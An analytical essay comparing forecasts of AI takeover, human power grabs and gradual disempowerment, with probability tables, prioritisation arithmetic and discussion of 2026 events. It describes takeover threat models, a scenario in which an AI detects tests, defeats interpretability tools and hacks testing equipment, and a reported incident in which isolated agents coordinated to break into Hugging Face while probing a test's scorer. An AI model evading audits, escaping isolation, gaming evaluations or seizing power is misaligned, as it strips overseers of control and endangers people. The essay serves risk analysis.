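Each loss makes the others harder to resist. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't. Kulveit and colleagues argue that all this could happen even if AI systems did what their designers intended. Christiano's story, by contrast, requires developers to train AI on the wrong targets.

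Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people may be rich but have less and less say over the economy. In the severe one, they can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours that there might be a long, comfortable period before machines and people had to compete for some scarce resource. He compared humans to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth.

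*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because mass unemployment, for example, could lead to unrest that disrupts chip factories or data centres, and the process might then stop partway.

### Four explanations for the missing number

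**Gradual loss of control has no clear date.** *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that it doesn't come from a single agent causing a single defining event. A forecaster can ask whether a coup will happen by 2040, but it is harder to say when people have lost their influence.

This explains only part of the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about authoritarian governments also covered a gradual change, but it was answerable because it used an index with a cut-off. AI takeover can also happen without a visible event, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*, yet forecasters publish probabilities for it.

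Gradual disempowerment has no agreed measure. Duvenaud said in an August 2025 interview that a measure is hard to create because its designers must define what a group of people wants and what would have happened if they had wanted something else. At the time, his co-author Deger Turan, the head of Metaculus, was working with others on a "Gradual Disempowerment Index".

**Gradual disempowerment can end in a coup or an AI takeover.** Duvenaud thinks the most likely future begins with some gradual disempowerment, perhaps until much of the military is automated, followed by a quick coup or AI takeover. Anyone who sorted futures by how they end would count this as a power grab or a takeover.

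Classifying futures by who ends up in control could hide most of the risk from a gradual loss of human influence. Suppose a forecaster thinks people will gradually lose most of their influence in 50% of futures. Misaligned AI then takes over in 60% of those, a person or small group does in 20%, and nobody does in the remaining 20%. These futures would add 30 percentage points to her published estimate for AI takeover, 10 to her estimate for power grabs, and only 10 to her estimate for uncontrolled outcomes. The gradual loss of influence would be involved in five times as many bad futures as that last estimate suggests.

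**People disagree about whether such an outcome is a catastrophe.** Kulveit and colleagues consider even the milder form, in which living standards might never fall, an enormous loss of human potential. Others might welcome a future in which flourishing AI systems replaced humans, or might care more about comfort than power.

This makes it hard to include gradual disempowerment in an overall probability of doom, but forecasters can still estimate how likely the event itself is. Researchers could ask survey respondents how likely people are to lose control of their institutions and, separately, how bad that would be.

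**Survey designers group outcomes no one controls with other outcomes.** AI Impacts' extinction questions group them with AI takeover. In the 2020 survey of safety researchers, the only kind of drift with its own option was easy-to-measure goals, so respondents who had another kind in mind had to use "other", which received a median of 20%. Respondents did give probabilities for easy-to-measure goals, so better questions would fix this part of the problem.

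### The figures that exist

Critch's post gives no probability for any of its stories, and Kulveit and colleagues' summary calls the risk "substantial" but gives no number. Duvenaud has given overall probabilities of doom in interviews. An anonymous alignment researcher at a major AI company gave another figure in AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, and a commenter gave one in an online discussion of the disempowerment paper.

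| Who | Probability | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 survey, median respondent | 10–12.5% | None | Share of AI catastrophes due to easy-to-measure goals |
| Duvenaud | 70–80% | By 2100 | Almost everything he values has been destroyed, by any route |
| Anonymous researcher | 85% | By 2100 | Permanent human disempowerment |
| Commenter | About 40% | None | Gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and loss of democracy |

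The survey figure is the closest to a probability of an uncontrolled outcome, but it is conditional on an existential catastrophe. Multiplying it by the survey's 10% estimate for any such catastrophe gives roughly 1%, which leaves out the other ways control could be lost.

When 80,000 Hours asked Duvenaud to divide the probability of a bad outcome between sudden and gradual disempowerment, he gave a single total, 70–80%, without dividing it. Four months earlier, Doom Debates' *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)* (2025) had reported a slightly higher total.

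Duvenaud's total depends heavily on his values. He said it would be 5–10% if he counted a future of flourishing competition as good, even if humans had been replaced. That 5–10% would be the risk that a stable world power locked in the wrong values. The other 60 to 75 percentage points therefore depend on his judgement that whatever wins an open-ended competition probably won't be worth having.

Those points aren't an estimate of uncontrolled outcomes either, because he expects a faster takeover to interrupt the slide in many futures. He also had only weak intuitions about whether competition would prevail over a single world power, and said nobody should take his answer very seriously.

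The anonymous researcher gave a 25% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100. If all of that counts as disempowerment, the other 60 percentage points of the 85% disempowerment estimate cover futures in which people survive without power. Those futures include both worlds ruled by misaligned AI and worlds that no one controls.

The commenter's 40% is easier to compare with takeover, because the same person put direct takeover by scheming AI at about 10% after safety measures. But the 40% combines gradual disempowerment with human power grabs. Power grabs would be about as likely as takeover if they made up 10 of the 40 points, and about three times as likely if they made up 30. The 24 points left over in Christiano's 2023 estimates combine outcomes in the same way.

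### Would aligned AI prevent it?

One good reason to give outcomes no one controls a low probability is that people with trustworthy AI advisers would see the danger coming. The advisers could warn voters that a policy would take away their influence, and help rival companies or countries agree on limits. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* made a similar objection to the claim that technical safety work isn't enough, arguing that corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it, would address just this sort of problem.

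Duvenaud called AI advice "the biggest reason for hope", but he doubts that it would be enough. People can all see a disaster approaching and still fail to coordinate, as he said happened with the First World War and happens in companies that become more bureaucratic even though everyone knows it. Governments might also refuse to let citizens have AI that fully served their interests, since it could help them organise very effective protests, and officials would then have better advice than the public.

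He also expects capable AI to spread gradually, with powerful people getting it first and mostly using it for their own ends. He thinks the results would probably be good if everyone received an excellent AI adviser on the same day and asked it what would be best for humanity.

These replies show how good advice could fail, but not that it usually would. Duvenaud himself says it isn't clear whether better coordination or stronger competition will win in the long run. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that international competition would be fierce enough to force governments to take away people's rights while the public still had money and a strong interest in resisting.

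Another objection is that looking after people may cost too little to matter. Someone in the discussion under Critch's post imagined an economy in which the average owner reinvests 99% of income, while owners who also spend money on human needs reinvest 95%. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the objector estimated, the second group's share of the world would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the loss is even smaller:

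10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

The group would keep about 69% of its original share and be thousands of times richer.

A defender of the Production Web replied that the important advantage comes early. Within one country, a business culture that cares only about growth could expand in steps too small to alarm regulators. Rival countries would then copy it to keep up, and by the time leaders wanted to restrain it, they might not have the power. The objector wanted to know why the growth-only culture would outcompete people who cared about human welfare but also invested for the future. Without an answer, there is little reason to think the Production Web is likely, though it remains possible.

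### A question forecasters could answer

A forecasting platform could ask whether, by the end of 2060, at least five of the world's ten largest economies will have met all of these conditions for five years in a row. The thresholds are illustrative.

- Pay for human work makes up less than 10% of national income.
- Household spending makes up less than 20% of GDP.
- Voters or legislators have decided to reduce the role of AI in the economy or the state, and four years later the government still hasn't managed to do it.
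- An independent panel finds that no person, group or AI system with unified aims controls national policy.

Statistics offices could check the first two conditions. The third tests whether people have lost influence as well as income, since a population that lived on dividends might still control its government. The fourth excludes AI takeovers and human power grabs.

This would work better as two questions, one about whether the first three conditions will be met and another about who will be in control if they are. A forecaster who answered 30% to the first and gave "nobody" a 40% chance on the second would put an uncontrolled outcome at 12%. The other 18% would be her probability that the three conditions are met and someone is in control.

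The question would still miss some important cases. If AI-made media persuaded people not to want more control, they might never vote to reduce the role of AI, and the third condition would never be met. A government could also keep wages high by paying people for unnecessary jobs. Duvenaud described something like this in Saudi Arabia, where many relatives of the princes have such jobs but little political freedom. A flash war could kill everyone before the five years were up.

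Early trends could also mislead forecasters. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while as AI automates more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. A forecaster who looked only at wages during the rise would see no sign of the coming collapse.

Duvenaud doubts that the share of people in work is the right thing to ask about. He and a few others have been training language models only on text written before a cut-off such as 1930, then testing how well they predict later headlines. If the method works on the past, they hope to use it with a current model to predict headlines from 2035. This would avoid choosing thresholds in advance, but the scores can depend on trivial details of wording, such as whether a model predicts a president's future nickname.

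No question with a deadline can establish that a loss of control is permanent. A country that met all four conditions for five years might recover in the sixth. Requiring the conditions to last twenty years would rule out more of the temporary cases, but people would lose more of their power to act on the answer while they waited for it.

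## How far the ratio of takeover to power grab differs, and why

Tom Davidson put AI takeover and a coup in the United States at about 10% each, a takeover-to-power-grab ratio of about 1. Few others have compared the two directly, but several other sources contain enough information to compute a rough ratio or a lower limit for one. In the table, "at most" marks figures that combine power grabs with other disasters.

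| Source | Date | AI takeover | Human power grab | Time limit | Conditional on | Ratio | Origin of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI safety researchers | Aug 2020 | 30–36% | 15–18% (any misuse) | None | An existential catastrophe | About 2 | Computed |
| Carlsmith, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* | Apr 2021 | 5% | | 2070 | | | |
| Christiano | Apr 2023 | 22% | At most 24% | Ten years after powerful AI | | At least 0.9 | Computed |
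| Superforecasters | May 2023 | 0.5–2.5% | | 2070 | | | |
| Manifold, second market | May 2025 | 30% (extinction) | 9% (AI-Dystopia) | 2150 | | 3.3 | Computed |
| Metaculus | Jul 2025 | 16.5% (extinction) | 24.7% (AI-Dystopia) | 2050 | | 0.7 | Computed |
| Davidson, on AXRP | Aug 2025 | 10% | 10% (US only) | None | | About 1 | His own |
| Team at the AI Futures Project | Oct 2025 | | 2–20% (chief executive only) | None | No AI takeover | | |
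| Delphi panel | Sep–Nov 2025 | 17% (any misalignment) | 18% (any power centralisation) | Sep 2030 | No new safeguards | 0.9 | Computed |
| Manifold, first market | Dec 2025 | 7% (extinction) | 9% (AI-Dystopia) | 2150 | | 0.8 | Computed |
| Alexander, *My AI Opinions* | Jun 2026 | 20% | At most 24% | None | | At least 0.8 | Computed |
| Greenblatt | | 35% | At most 15% | None | | At least 2.3 | Computed |
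| Commenter on gradual disempowerment | | 10% | At most 40% | None | | At least 0.25 | Computed |

The ratios from surveys and forecasting platforms are the least reliable, because the categories "misuse", "AI-Dystopia" and "power centralisation" all include futures in which nobody seizes power. The lower limits for Christiano, Alexander and Greenblatt count only power grabs that do permanent or catastrophic damage. If only a quarter of Christiano's 24 percentage points were power grabs, his ratio would be about 3.7. Including temporary power grabs would lower that ratio.

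Mixing conditional and unconditional figures can also produce a wrong ratio. In one online discussion, someone summarizing a forecaster's estimates divided a 25% chance of AI takeover by a 38% chance of any AI catastrophe, and concluded that takeover was about two-thirds of the risk. A commenter pointed out that the 38% was conditional on people developing advanced AI, while the 25% was not. The forecaster gave that development an 81% chance, so the chance of takeover given advanced AI was 25 ÷ 81, or 31%, which was 82% of the risk. The correction changes the ratio of takeover to all other AI catastrophes from 1.9 to 4.4.

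### Two camps outside the table

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect superintelligence to escape the control of whoever builds it. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the "extinction doctrine". They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, who wrote in *Time* that everyone will die if people go ahead with building superintelligence.

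They contrast it with the "dominance doctrine", the view that the first country or company to build superintelligence could overpower all the others. The two camps mostly agree about how fast AI will improve, and they agree that people could not control an unaligned superintelligence. They differ on whether developers will solve alignment in time.

That disagreement largely determines what each camp should think about power grabs. On the dominance view, a general with a superintelligence could rule for as long as he liked, while on the extinction view he and everyone else would soon lose power to it. A coup with weaker AI could still succeed for a few years on the extinction view, but a lasting human power grab would be very unlikely.

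Amadori and colleagues reproduce a Wikipedia list that puts Yudkowsky's probability of doom above 95%. If all of that is AI takeover, less than 5% is left, so his ratio of takeover to power grab is above 19 even if every remaining future contains a power grab. If only one in ten of them does, the ratio is above 190.

The same list is a poor source for other people's ratios. Amadori and colleagues describe its figures as the risk of extinction from losing control of superintelligence, but the Wikipedia definition they quote covers any existential catastrophe from AI. The list gives Christiano 50%, which is close to his own 46% for a spoiled future from any cause and more than double his 22% for takeover. It gives Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, 10–25%, which he has said includes people misusing AI and AI provoking conflict between people.

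The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are at the other extreme. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They reject attempts to put probabilities on AI catastrophe, so they give no ratio. They worry more about concentrated power and argue that restricting advanced AI to a few trusted organisations would make it worse.

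Their position resembles what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine", the view that AI will take over many human tasks without wiping people out or enabling one actor to seize control of all the others. Someone with that view could expect a lot of surveillance and inequality while putting both AI takeover and a worldwide power grab close to zero. Asking for their ratio would then be pointless, because two forecasters with almost identical expectations could have very different ratios. One who gave takeover 0.1% and a power grab 0.05% would have a ratio of 2, and one who reversed the figures would have a ratio of 0.5.

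### Agreeing about coups, disagreeing about alignment

The rule for converting conditional probabilities explains how the ratios can differ so much. If m is the probability of AI takeover and g is the probability of a power grab given no AI takeover, then:

ratio = m ÷ ((1 − m) × g)

The odds of AI takeover, m ÷ (1 − m), rise slowly at first and then very steeply as m approaches 100%. In the table, 2% is the lowest guess by anyone at the AI Futures Project, and 30% is the share Alexander gives to every other kind of permanent loss.

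| AI takeover (m) | Power grab, if g is 10% | Ratio, if g is 2% | Ratio, if g is 10% | Ratio, if g is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 9% | 5.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 8% | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 35% | 6.5% | 27 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5% | 50 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1% | 450 | 90 | 30 |

With g fixed at 10%, raising m from 5% to 90% multiplies the ratio by about 170. It also lowers the published probability of a power grab from 9.5% to 1%. A reader who saw only those two figures might wrongly conclude that the forecaster who gave 1% trusted generals and chief executives more.

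Davidson's figures can show how much of the disagreement between real forecasters might arise this way. His 10% for each outcome implies a g of about 11%, if the two outcomes are exclusive. If the other forecasters accepted that 11% and differed only in their takeover estimates, Carlsmith's original 5% would give a ratio of about 0.5, Greenblatt's 35% would give 4.8, and Yudkowsky's 95% would give about 170.

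Alignment explains less of the disagreement among people with moderate views. Raising the probability of takeover from 10% to 35% multiplies its odds by just under five, whereas guesses for g differ by a factor of ten within the AI Futures Project's team alone. Two forecasters who both put takeover at 20% could have ratios of 12.5 and 1.25 if one put g at 2% and the other at 20%.

A forecaster's own ratio may depend on how hard a company works on alignment. *My AI Opinions* puts the probability of doom 20 percentage points higher with a neglected alignment team than with an excellent, well-resourced one. If the probability were 10% with the excellent team and 30% with the neglected one, a g of 10% would give ratios of 1.1 and 4.3 respectively.

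The value of g also depends on which countries count. Davidson told AXRP that a coup in a weak country would be awful for its people but might matter little to anyone concerned only with who controls space in the long run. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, as republished by The Cognitive Revolution, he described other cases that a US-only estimate would miss:

- The United States stays democratic while Xi Jinping uses AI to make his control of China permanent.
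- The United States sells India AI systems that are secretly loyal to American interests.
- American officials give chosen foreign politicians exclusive access to superintelligent AI to help them win power.

Only the last two clearly involve someone gaining power they did not have before. A forecaster who counts all three could reasonably have a g several times as high as one who considers only a US coup.

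### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Alexander gives a 25% chance that it will take less than a year to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that outdoes the top human geniuses in most fields, and a 50% chance that it will take less than four years. His median estimate is that AI will take longer, about ten years, to actually do half of those jobs, so superhuman AI would come first.

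A fast takeoff raises m because it leaves less time to find and fix misalignment. It also raises g. On the dominance view, AI that does AI research would keep widening the leader's advantage, so a lead of a few months could become impossible to close. Davidson said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that he wouldn't see a risk of a US coup within five years if AI couldn't speed up AI research.

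The slow spread of AI through the economy partly offsets this. To seize power, a company with a superintelligence in its data centre but no AI in the army would need to build its own weapons, hack existing ones or persuade people to help. A misaligned AI would face much the same obstacles. A faster takeoff makes both dangers worse and slow adoption hinders both, so takeoff speed may change the total risk a lot but the ratio very little.

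### The number of leading developers

Davidson told AXRP that two separate AI companies would bring many of the benefits of competition. Each could train its systems independently and use them to check the other company's systems for secret loyalties.

The AI Futures Project's story about a chief executive who takes over suggests that two developers protect each other only if neither has a large lead. In the story, rival companies are suspicious and get permission to audit the leader's AI with their own. The leader's AI is so far ahead that it recognises the tests, defeats the rivals' tools for reading its internal workings and hacks the testing equipment. The results come back clean, and officials dismiss the rivals' remaining doubts as envy.

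Close competition between developers may also make AI takeover more likely, since each has less time for safety work. So more developers should usually lower g and may raise m, both of which raise the ratio. Merging the developers into one national project could do the reverse, though Davidson thinks a very carefully designed project might have a lower coup risk than the largely unregulated companies of 2025. He expects several regulated projects to be safer still.

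### The strength of institutions

Good institutions may reduce the chance of a power grab more than the chance of AI takeover. The AI Futures Project argues that a sufficiently concerned government could stop company insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. It recommends tamper-proof oversight of every employee, and monitoring systems that no single person or AI fully understands.

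That argument works best when the plotter is a chief executive, because a president may be in charge of the officials responsible for oversight. Davidson also said in 2025 that measures of American democracy, such as press freedom and the fairness of elections, had been getting worse.

Institutions also have to decide what it would mean for an AI to obey the law. On AXRP, Filan worried that AI soldiers who followed the law too strictly could make a country too stable, since the United States began with an illegal breakaway. He also joked that the law can be unclear, saying he was only 90% sure the US Air Force was constitutional because the Constitution mentions an army and a navy. Davidson replied that any automated army would implicitly include a decision about whom to support in a constitutional crisis. He suggested having AI predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting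 in good faith, so that judges who joined a plot couldn't authorise it.

The figures in this table are invented, but they show how the three factors can affect the ratio:

| Situation | AI takeover (m) | Power grab given no takeover (g) | Power grab, unconditional | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 10% | 5% | 4.5% | 2.2 |
| Fast takeoff | 30% | 15% | 10.5% | 2.9 |
| One developer far ahead | 20% | 20% | 16% | 1.3 |
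| Three close rivals | 25% | 8% | 6% | 4.2 |
| Weak institutions | 15% | 15% | 12.8% | 1.2 |
| Strong institutions | 12% | 3% | 2.6% | 4.5 |

The ratio can be high even when the combined risk is relatively low. Strong institutions give the highest ratio in the table because they make coups much less likely and takeover only slightly less likely. The two risks together come to about 15%, compared with about 28% when institutions are weak.

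### Did the events of 2026 change the estimates?

Every split in the first table predates the July attack on Hugging Face and the September accord at the White House, so none can show whether either event changed a forecaster's mind. Greenblatt's August estimate, made after the attack, puts the chance of takeover by 2040 at 35–40%, but without a matching figure for power grabs it doesn't give a new ratio. Readers can still compare the events with the arguments behind the older figures.

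Earlier in the year, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reassessed the risk in light of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The essay supports Anthropic's decision to limit access but predicts that similar abilities will reach rival companies and eventually freely available models. Fewer people, with less expertise, could then attack important digital infrastructure. The essay also notes that Mythos scores remarkably well on alignment tests.

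Together, those two claims would lower m and raise g, which would reduce the ratio. But disrupting a power grid is much easier than governing a country afterwards. And if many groups get the same tools, none of them has the exclusive access that, according to Forethought's report, makes a coup most plausible.

The July attack was more direct evidence about AI systems acting without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack, according to the report. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

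This is a reason to raise m, especially for anyone who doubted that AI systems would cooperate with one another without being told to. It is weaker evidence that AI systems seek lasting power, since the agents' apparent aim was limited to the test.

The attack is also mixed evidence about the risk of a coup. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. A company that slow to notice what its agents are doing might also miss a secret loyalty in them. But a chief executive who has seen hundreds of agents exceed their instructions has less reason to trust them to help with a coup.

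Someone who started with 10% for both m and g would have a ratio of 1.1. Raising only m to 15% would increase the ratio to 1.8, but raising both to 15% would increase it only to about 1.2. A forecaster could therefore become much more worried about both dangers while their ratio barely changed.

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. Davidson had asked for something close to outside auditing in 2025, when he said he knew of no evaluation organisation that certified AI systems as free of secret loyalties. If the auditors look for every kind of hidden goal, the accord could lower both m and the part of g that comes from chief executives.

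The accord does less to reduce the risk of a power grab by a president. Trump said he would personally name someone to oversee it. In 2025, a commenter on Forethought's announcement of its coup report warned that, in a "cynical world", leaders would respond to the danger of coups by installing their own allies to supervise AI companies. That would lower the risk of a corporate coup but raise the risk of an executive one, so g could rise or fall.

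## Why the less likely outcome can still deserve more effort

Someone who thinks AI takeover is five times as likely as a human power grab could still reasonably choose to work on power grabs. The choice depends on three quantities multiplied together:

priority = probability × badness × share of the risk that one more person would remove

80,000 Hours sorts much the same considerations into scale, neglectedness and solvability. Scale combines how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, while neglectedness and solvability determine how much an extra person or dollar achieves.

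Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem can usually take the easiest opportunities. Under the simple assumption that each doubling of the workforce removes the same share of the risk, an extra person achieves about a fifth as much in a field with five times as many people.

### When the two risks tie

Suppose the probability of AI takeover is 25%, the probability of a power grab is 5%, and each would do 100 units of harm. If one more person working on takeover would remove 0.01% of the takeover risk, the expected gain is 0.25 × 100 × 0.0001, or 0.0025 units. To achieve the same gain, one more person working on power grabs would have to remove 0.05% of the power-grab risk, five times as large a share.

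Other combinations also produce a tie if the advantages of working on power grabs multiply to five. In this table, tractability is the share of the risk that doubling the workforce would remove.

| Badness of a power grab, relative to takeover | Tractability, relative to takeover | People working on takeover for each person working on power grabs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | Same | 1 |
| Same | 5 times | 1 |
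| Same | Same | 5 |
| Half | Same | 10 |
| One-tenth | Twice | 25 |
| One-tenth | Same | 50 |

Rose Hadshar, a co-author of Forethought's coup report, thinks extreme power concentration is far more neglected than extinction risk. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025, she said it could be 1/100 as important as preventing extinction and still be competitive. If importance means probability times badness, then by her figure a power grab one-fifth as likely as takeover could be one-twentieth as bad and still be competitive.

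Her factor of 100 is rough. The 80,000 Hours profile she wrote counts a few dozen people working on AI-driven power concentration, so a hundredfold gap would mean that a few thousand work to prevent extinction. She gave no such count in the interview.

The assumption about doublings may also fail in a very new field, because its first members have to work out what the problem is. A grant-maker commenting on *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar's post introducing the profile, expected "rough going for the first 50 people". Some work could also do harm, and neglectedness is no reason to add people who would make the risk worse. 80,000 Hours warns that publicity about power grabs could give ambitious people the idea, or start a scramble in which each side tries to seize power before the others.

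### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) disputes the common assumption that rule by a human would be much less bad than rule by a misaligned AI. He published it as a rough research note in January 2025 and revised it in May.

He argues that evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and that ordinary life often still does. AI developers can reward good behaviour far more consistently and watch their systems far more closely, so he expects AI, on average, to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

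Davidson also posted the argument on the forum LessWrong as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, where a commenter objected that good behaviour in training proves little. The commenter argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well whatever its goals, because that earns a high reward until it has a chance to take over. The January text, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, said that developers only ever reward AI for "being" nice and helpful. The May version says "appearing" instead, which concedes much of the objection.

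Another commenter collected experiments with games. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for people. In another, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents reliably learned to cooperate, while groups of GPT-4o agents came to betray one another. As the commenter pointed out, the models had nothing to gain or lose, so the results are poor evidence about what a much more capable system would do with a whole country.

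The averages matter less than they seem to, because the comparison is between a person and an AI that would each seize power. Davidson accepts that this makes the AI look much worse, since a takeover suggests that alignment failed. But he distinguishes an AI's values from its restraint, meaning its willingness to accept correction and respect the law. An AI could share most human values and still lack restraint, so a takeover would be strong evidence of poor restraint but only moderate evidence of bad values. He also expects people who seize power to be unusually high in the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy.

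The best objection to Davidson's argument is that it works only if alignment is fairly easy. A commenter on LessWrong argued that the difficulty of alignment affects both how likely an AI is to take over and how bad its values will be if it does. People who think AI takeover is much more likely than a human power grab because they expect alignment to be hard should also expect an AI that takes over to have worse values, which weakens the argument for them.

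Davidson himself raises a related problem. Future systems will probably do much more of their training on automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward them for getting the job done, so they might learn to care about making progress every minute or staying on schedule. If such a system took over, it might use the future for something nearly worthless to people, though he expects some training in kindness would still preserve a lot of value. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this worry fairly well, since their apparent aim was limited to the test they were taking.

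He doubts that an AI's goals would be completely alien, because people and AI systems learn many of the same concepts. A critic answered that neural networks often learn goals their trainers never intended, such as identifying rulers in medical images instead of tumours. But a ruler is a familiar human concept. When someone else pointed out that a goal can be wrong without being incomprehensible, the critic called the objection reasonable.

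The strongest argument against human rulers is that people sometimes hurt others out of sadism or revenge, and an AI with strange goals would have neither motive. But almost no one wants humanity to go extinct, and people who survive under a tyrant might one day be free of him. One commenter thought this was too optimistic, because past conquerors needed other people, and a ruler who could replace everyone with more agreeable AI companions might not.

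Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence. He argues that an AI capable of taking over would probably avoid stupid and very damaging mistakes, but admits that a person who followed AI advice could do equally well. A dictator who had used AI to seize power would have access to that advice.

Overall, Davidson leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. One LessWrong reader read the same arguments and thought human takeover would probably be better. Davidson doesn't say how many times worse he thinks human takeover would be, and a small difference would be far short of the factor of five needed for a tie on badness alone. His argument is a stronger challenge to the bottom rows of the table, where a power grab is only one-tenth as bad as AI takeover.

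### How many people would die

The comparison is very different for someone who mainly cares about people alive today. Ryan Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, guesses that about half of them would die, in expectation, if misaligned AI took over. He puts the chance of human extinction within 300 years of a takeover at about 25%.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
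| Industrial expansion by AI | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die, including the extinction cases |
| AI that actively wants to kill or drastically alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people die in expectation |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%. In the roughly 75% of cases without extinction, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die. That adds 26 percentage points, so the expected share of people who die is about half.

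AI-run industry could kill everyone as a by-product, for example by boiling the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably delay its growth by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources that AI could eventually reach, so a very slight wish to spare people might be enough. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI would have such a wish, or that someone else would give it a reason to act as if it did. He puts the chance that this wouldn't be enough at 20%, for instance because rival AI systems were racing one another. The chance that people would be spared is then about 70% (0.85 × 0.8). A commenter put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%, which would cut the 70% to 12% or less.

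In the worked example, a 25% chance of takeover gives expected deaths of 12.5% of humanity. 80,000 Hours notes that the Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. If a world dictator did the same to humanity, a 5% chance of a power grab would give expected deaths of 1.25%. Takeover would then be ten times as important, even though it is only five times as likely.

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander thinks that secure rulers in a world of plenty would rarely be brutal, which suggests a much lower death toll. 80,000 Hours raises a similar argument but doesn't find it very convincing, because spite and fanatical ideologies would remain.

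Even if Alexander is right about most dictators, a few could do most of the harm. Suppose one dictator in twenty killed a quarter of humanity and the others killed nobody. A power grab would then kill 1.25% of people on average, and AI takeover would be 200 times as important in the example. Counting only deaths, work on power grabs would still be competitive if it were 200 times as neglected as work on takeover.

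For people who care mostly about the long-term future, the death toll makes less difference. Greenblatt says that raising his extinction estimate from 10% to 90% probably shouldn't change anyone's actions much, because even a takeover that killed no one would leave humans without power and probably make the future much worse.

Permanence matters more on this view, and Hadshar isn't sure that AI takeover would be more permanent than a human power grab. She told 80,000 Hours that if people survived, the AI might later change its goals or meet aliens. A human regime could also last a very long time if it had no foreign rivals, or if AI systems could enforce agreements forever. She is generally sceptical of claims that anything will last forever.

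In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar says it is unsettled how bad one-person rule would be. Some people argue that any dictator would eventually reflect on morality and do the right thing. Others think a single ruler might have peculiar values or never reflect at all, and so waste most of the future. Still others say it hardly matters whether a human or an AI ends up in charge, because most of the value is lost either way. If that last view is right, the two outcomes are equally bad and should be compared on probability, neglectedness and tractability.

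### Moving the danger from one plotter to another

A safeguard that appears to work may not reduce the total risk of a power grab by much. Hadshar warned on 80,000 Hours that some measures may only shift the risk from one actor to another. For example, government oversight of AI companies could stop a chief executive's coup but make it easier for officials to abuse their position.

Her less obvious example is an audit for secret loyalties. A well-meaning company might secretly build its AI so that the company could switch it off if a government tried to use it to seize power. An audit that prevented all secret loyalties would remove that protection too.

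Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 5% chance of a power grab consists of a 3% chance that company leaders seize power and a 2% chance that government officials do. New oversight halves the risk from company leaders to 1.5% but raises the risk from officials to 3%. The total falls by only half a percentage point, to 4.5%. Someone who measured only the effect on companies would see a reduction of 1.5 points, three times the actual benefit.

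Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, asked whether people could reduce the concentration of power or only change who ended up with it. Hadshar thought there was hope, because AI could make a large majority more powerful by helping its members coordinate. But the same tools could help plotters coordinate. She currently favours measures that work against several routes to power, such as greater transparency and better AI for courts, legislatures and investigative journalists.

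### Safeguards that affect both risks

Alignment audits could reduce the risks of both AI takeover and power grabs, as 80,000 Hours points out. Better security at AI companies could also help with both. A commenter on LessWrong described a company that holds back a dangerous model but fails to prevent its theft. Anyone able to steal it would probably be capable and ruthless.

In the worked example, a measure that removes 1% of each risk lowers the combined risk by 0.3 percentage points. If the two outcomes are equally bad, a measure aimed only at takeover would have to remove 1.2% of that risk to do as much good, and one aimed only at power grabs would have to remove 6%. The exact ratio between the risks therefore matters less when choosing measures that reduce both.

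A ban on superintelligence until people know how to make it safe could be another such measure. A commenter on *New 80k problem profile* criticised the profile for leaving it out. Hadshar replied that less capable AI might be enough to concentrate power dangerously, so a ban might have to cover those systems too and start quite soon.

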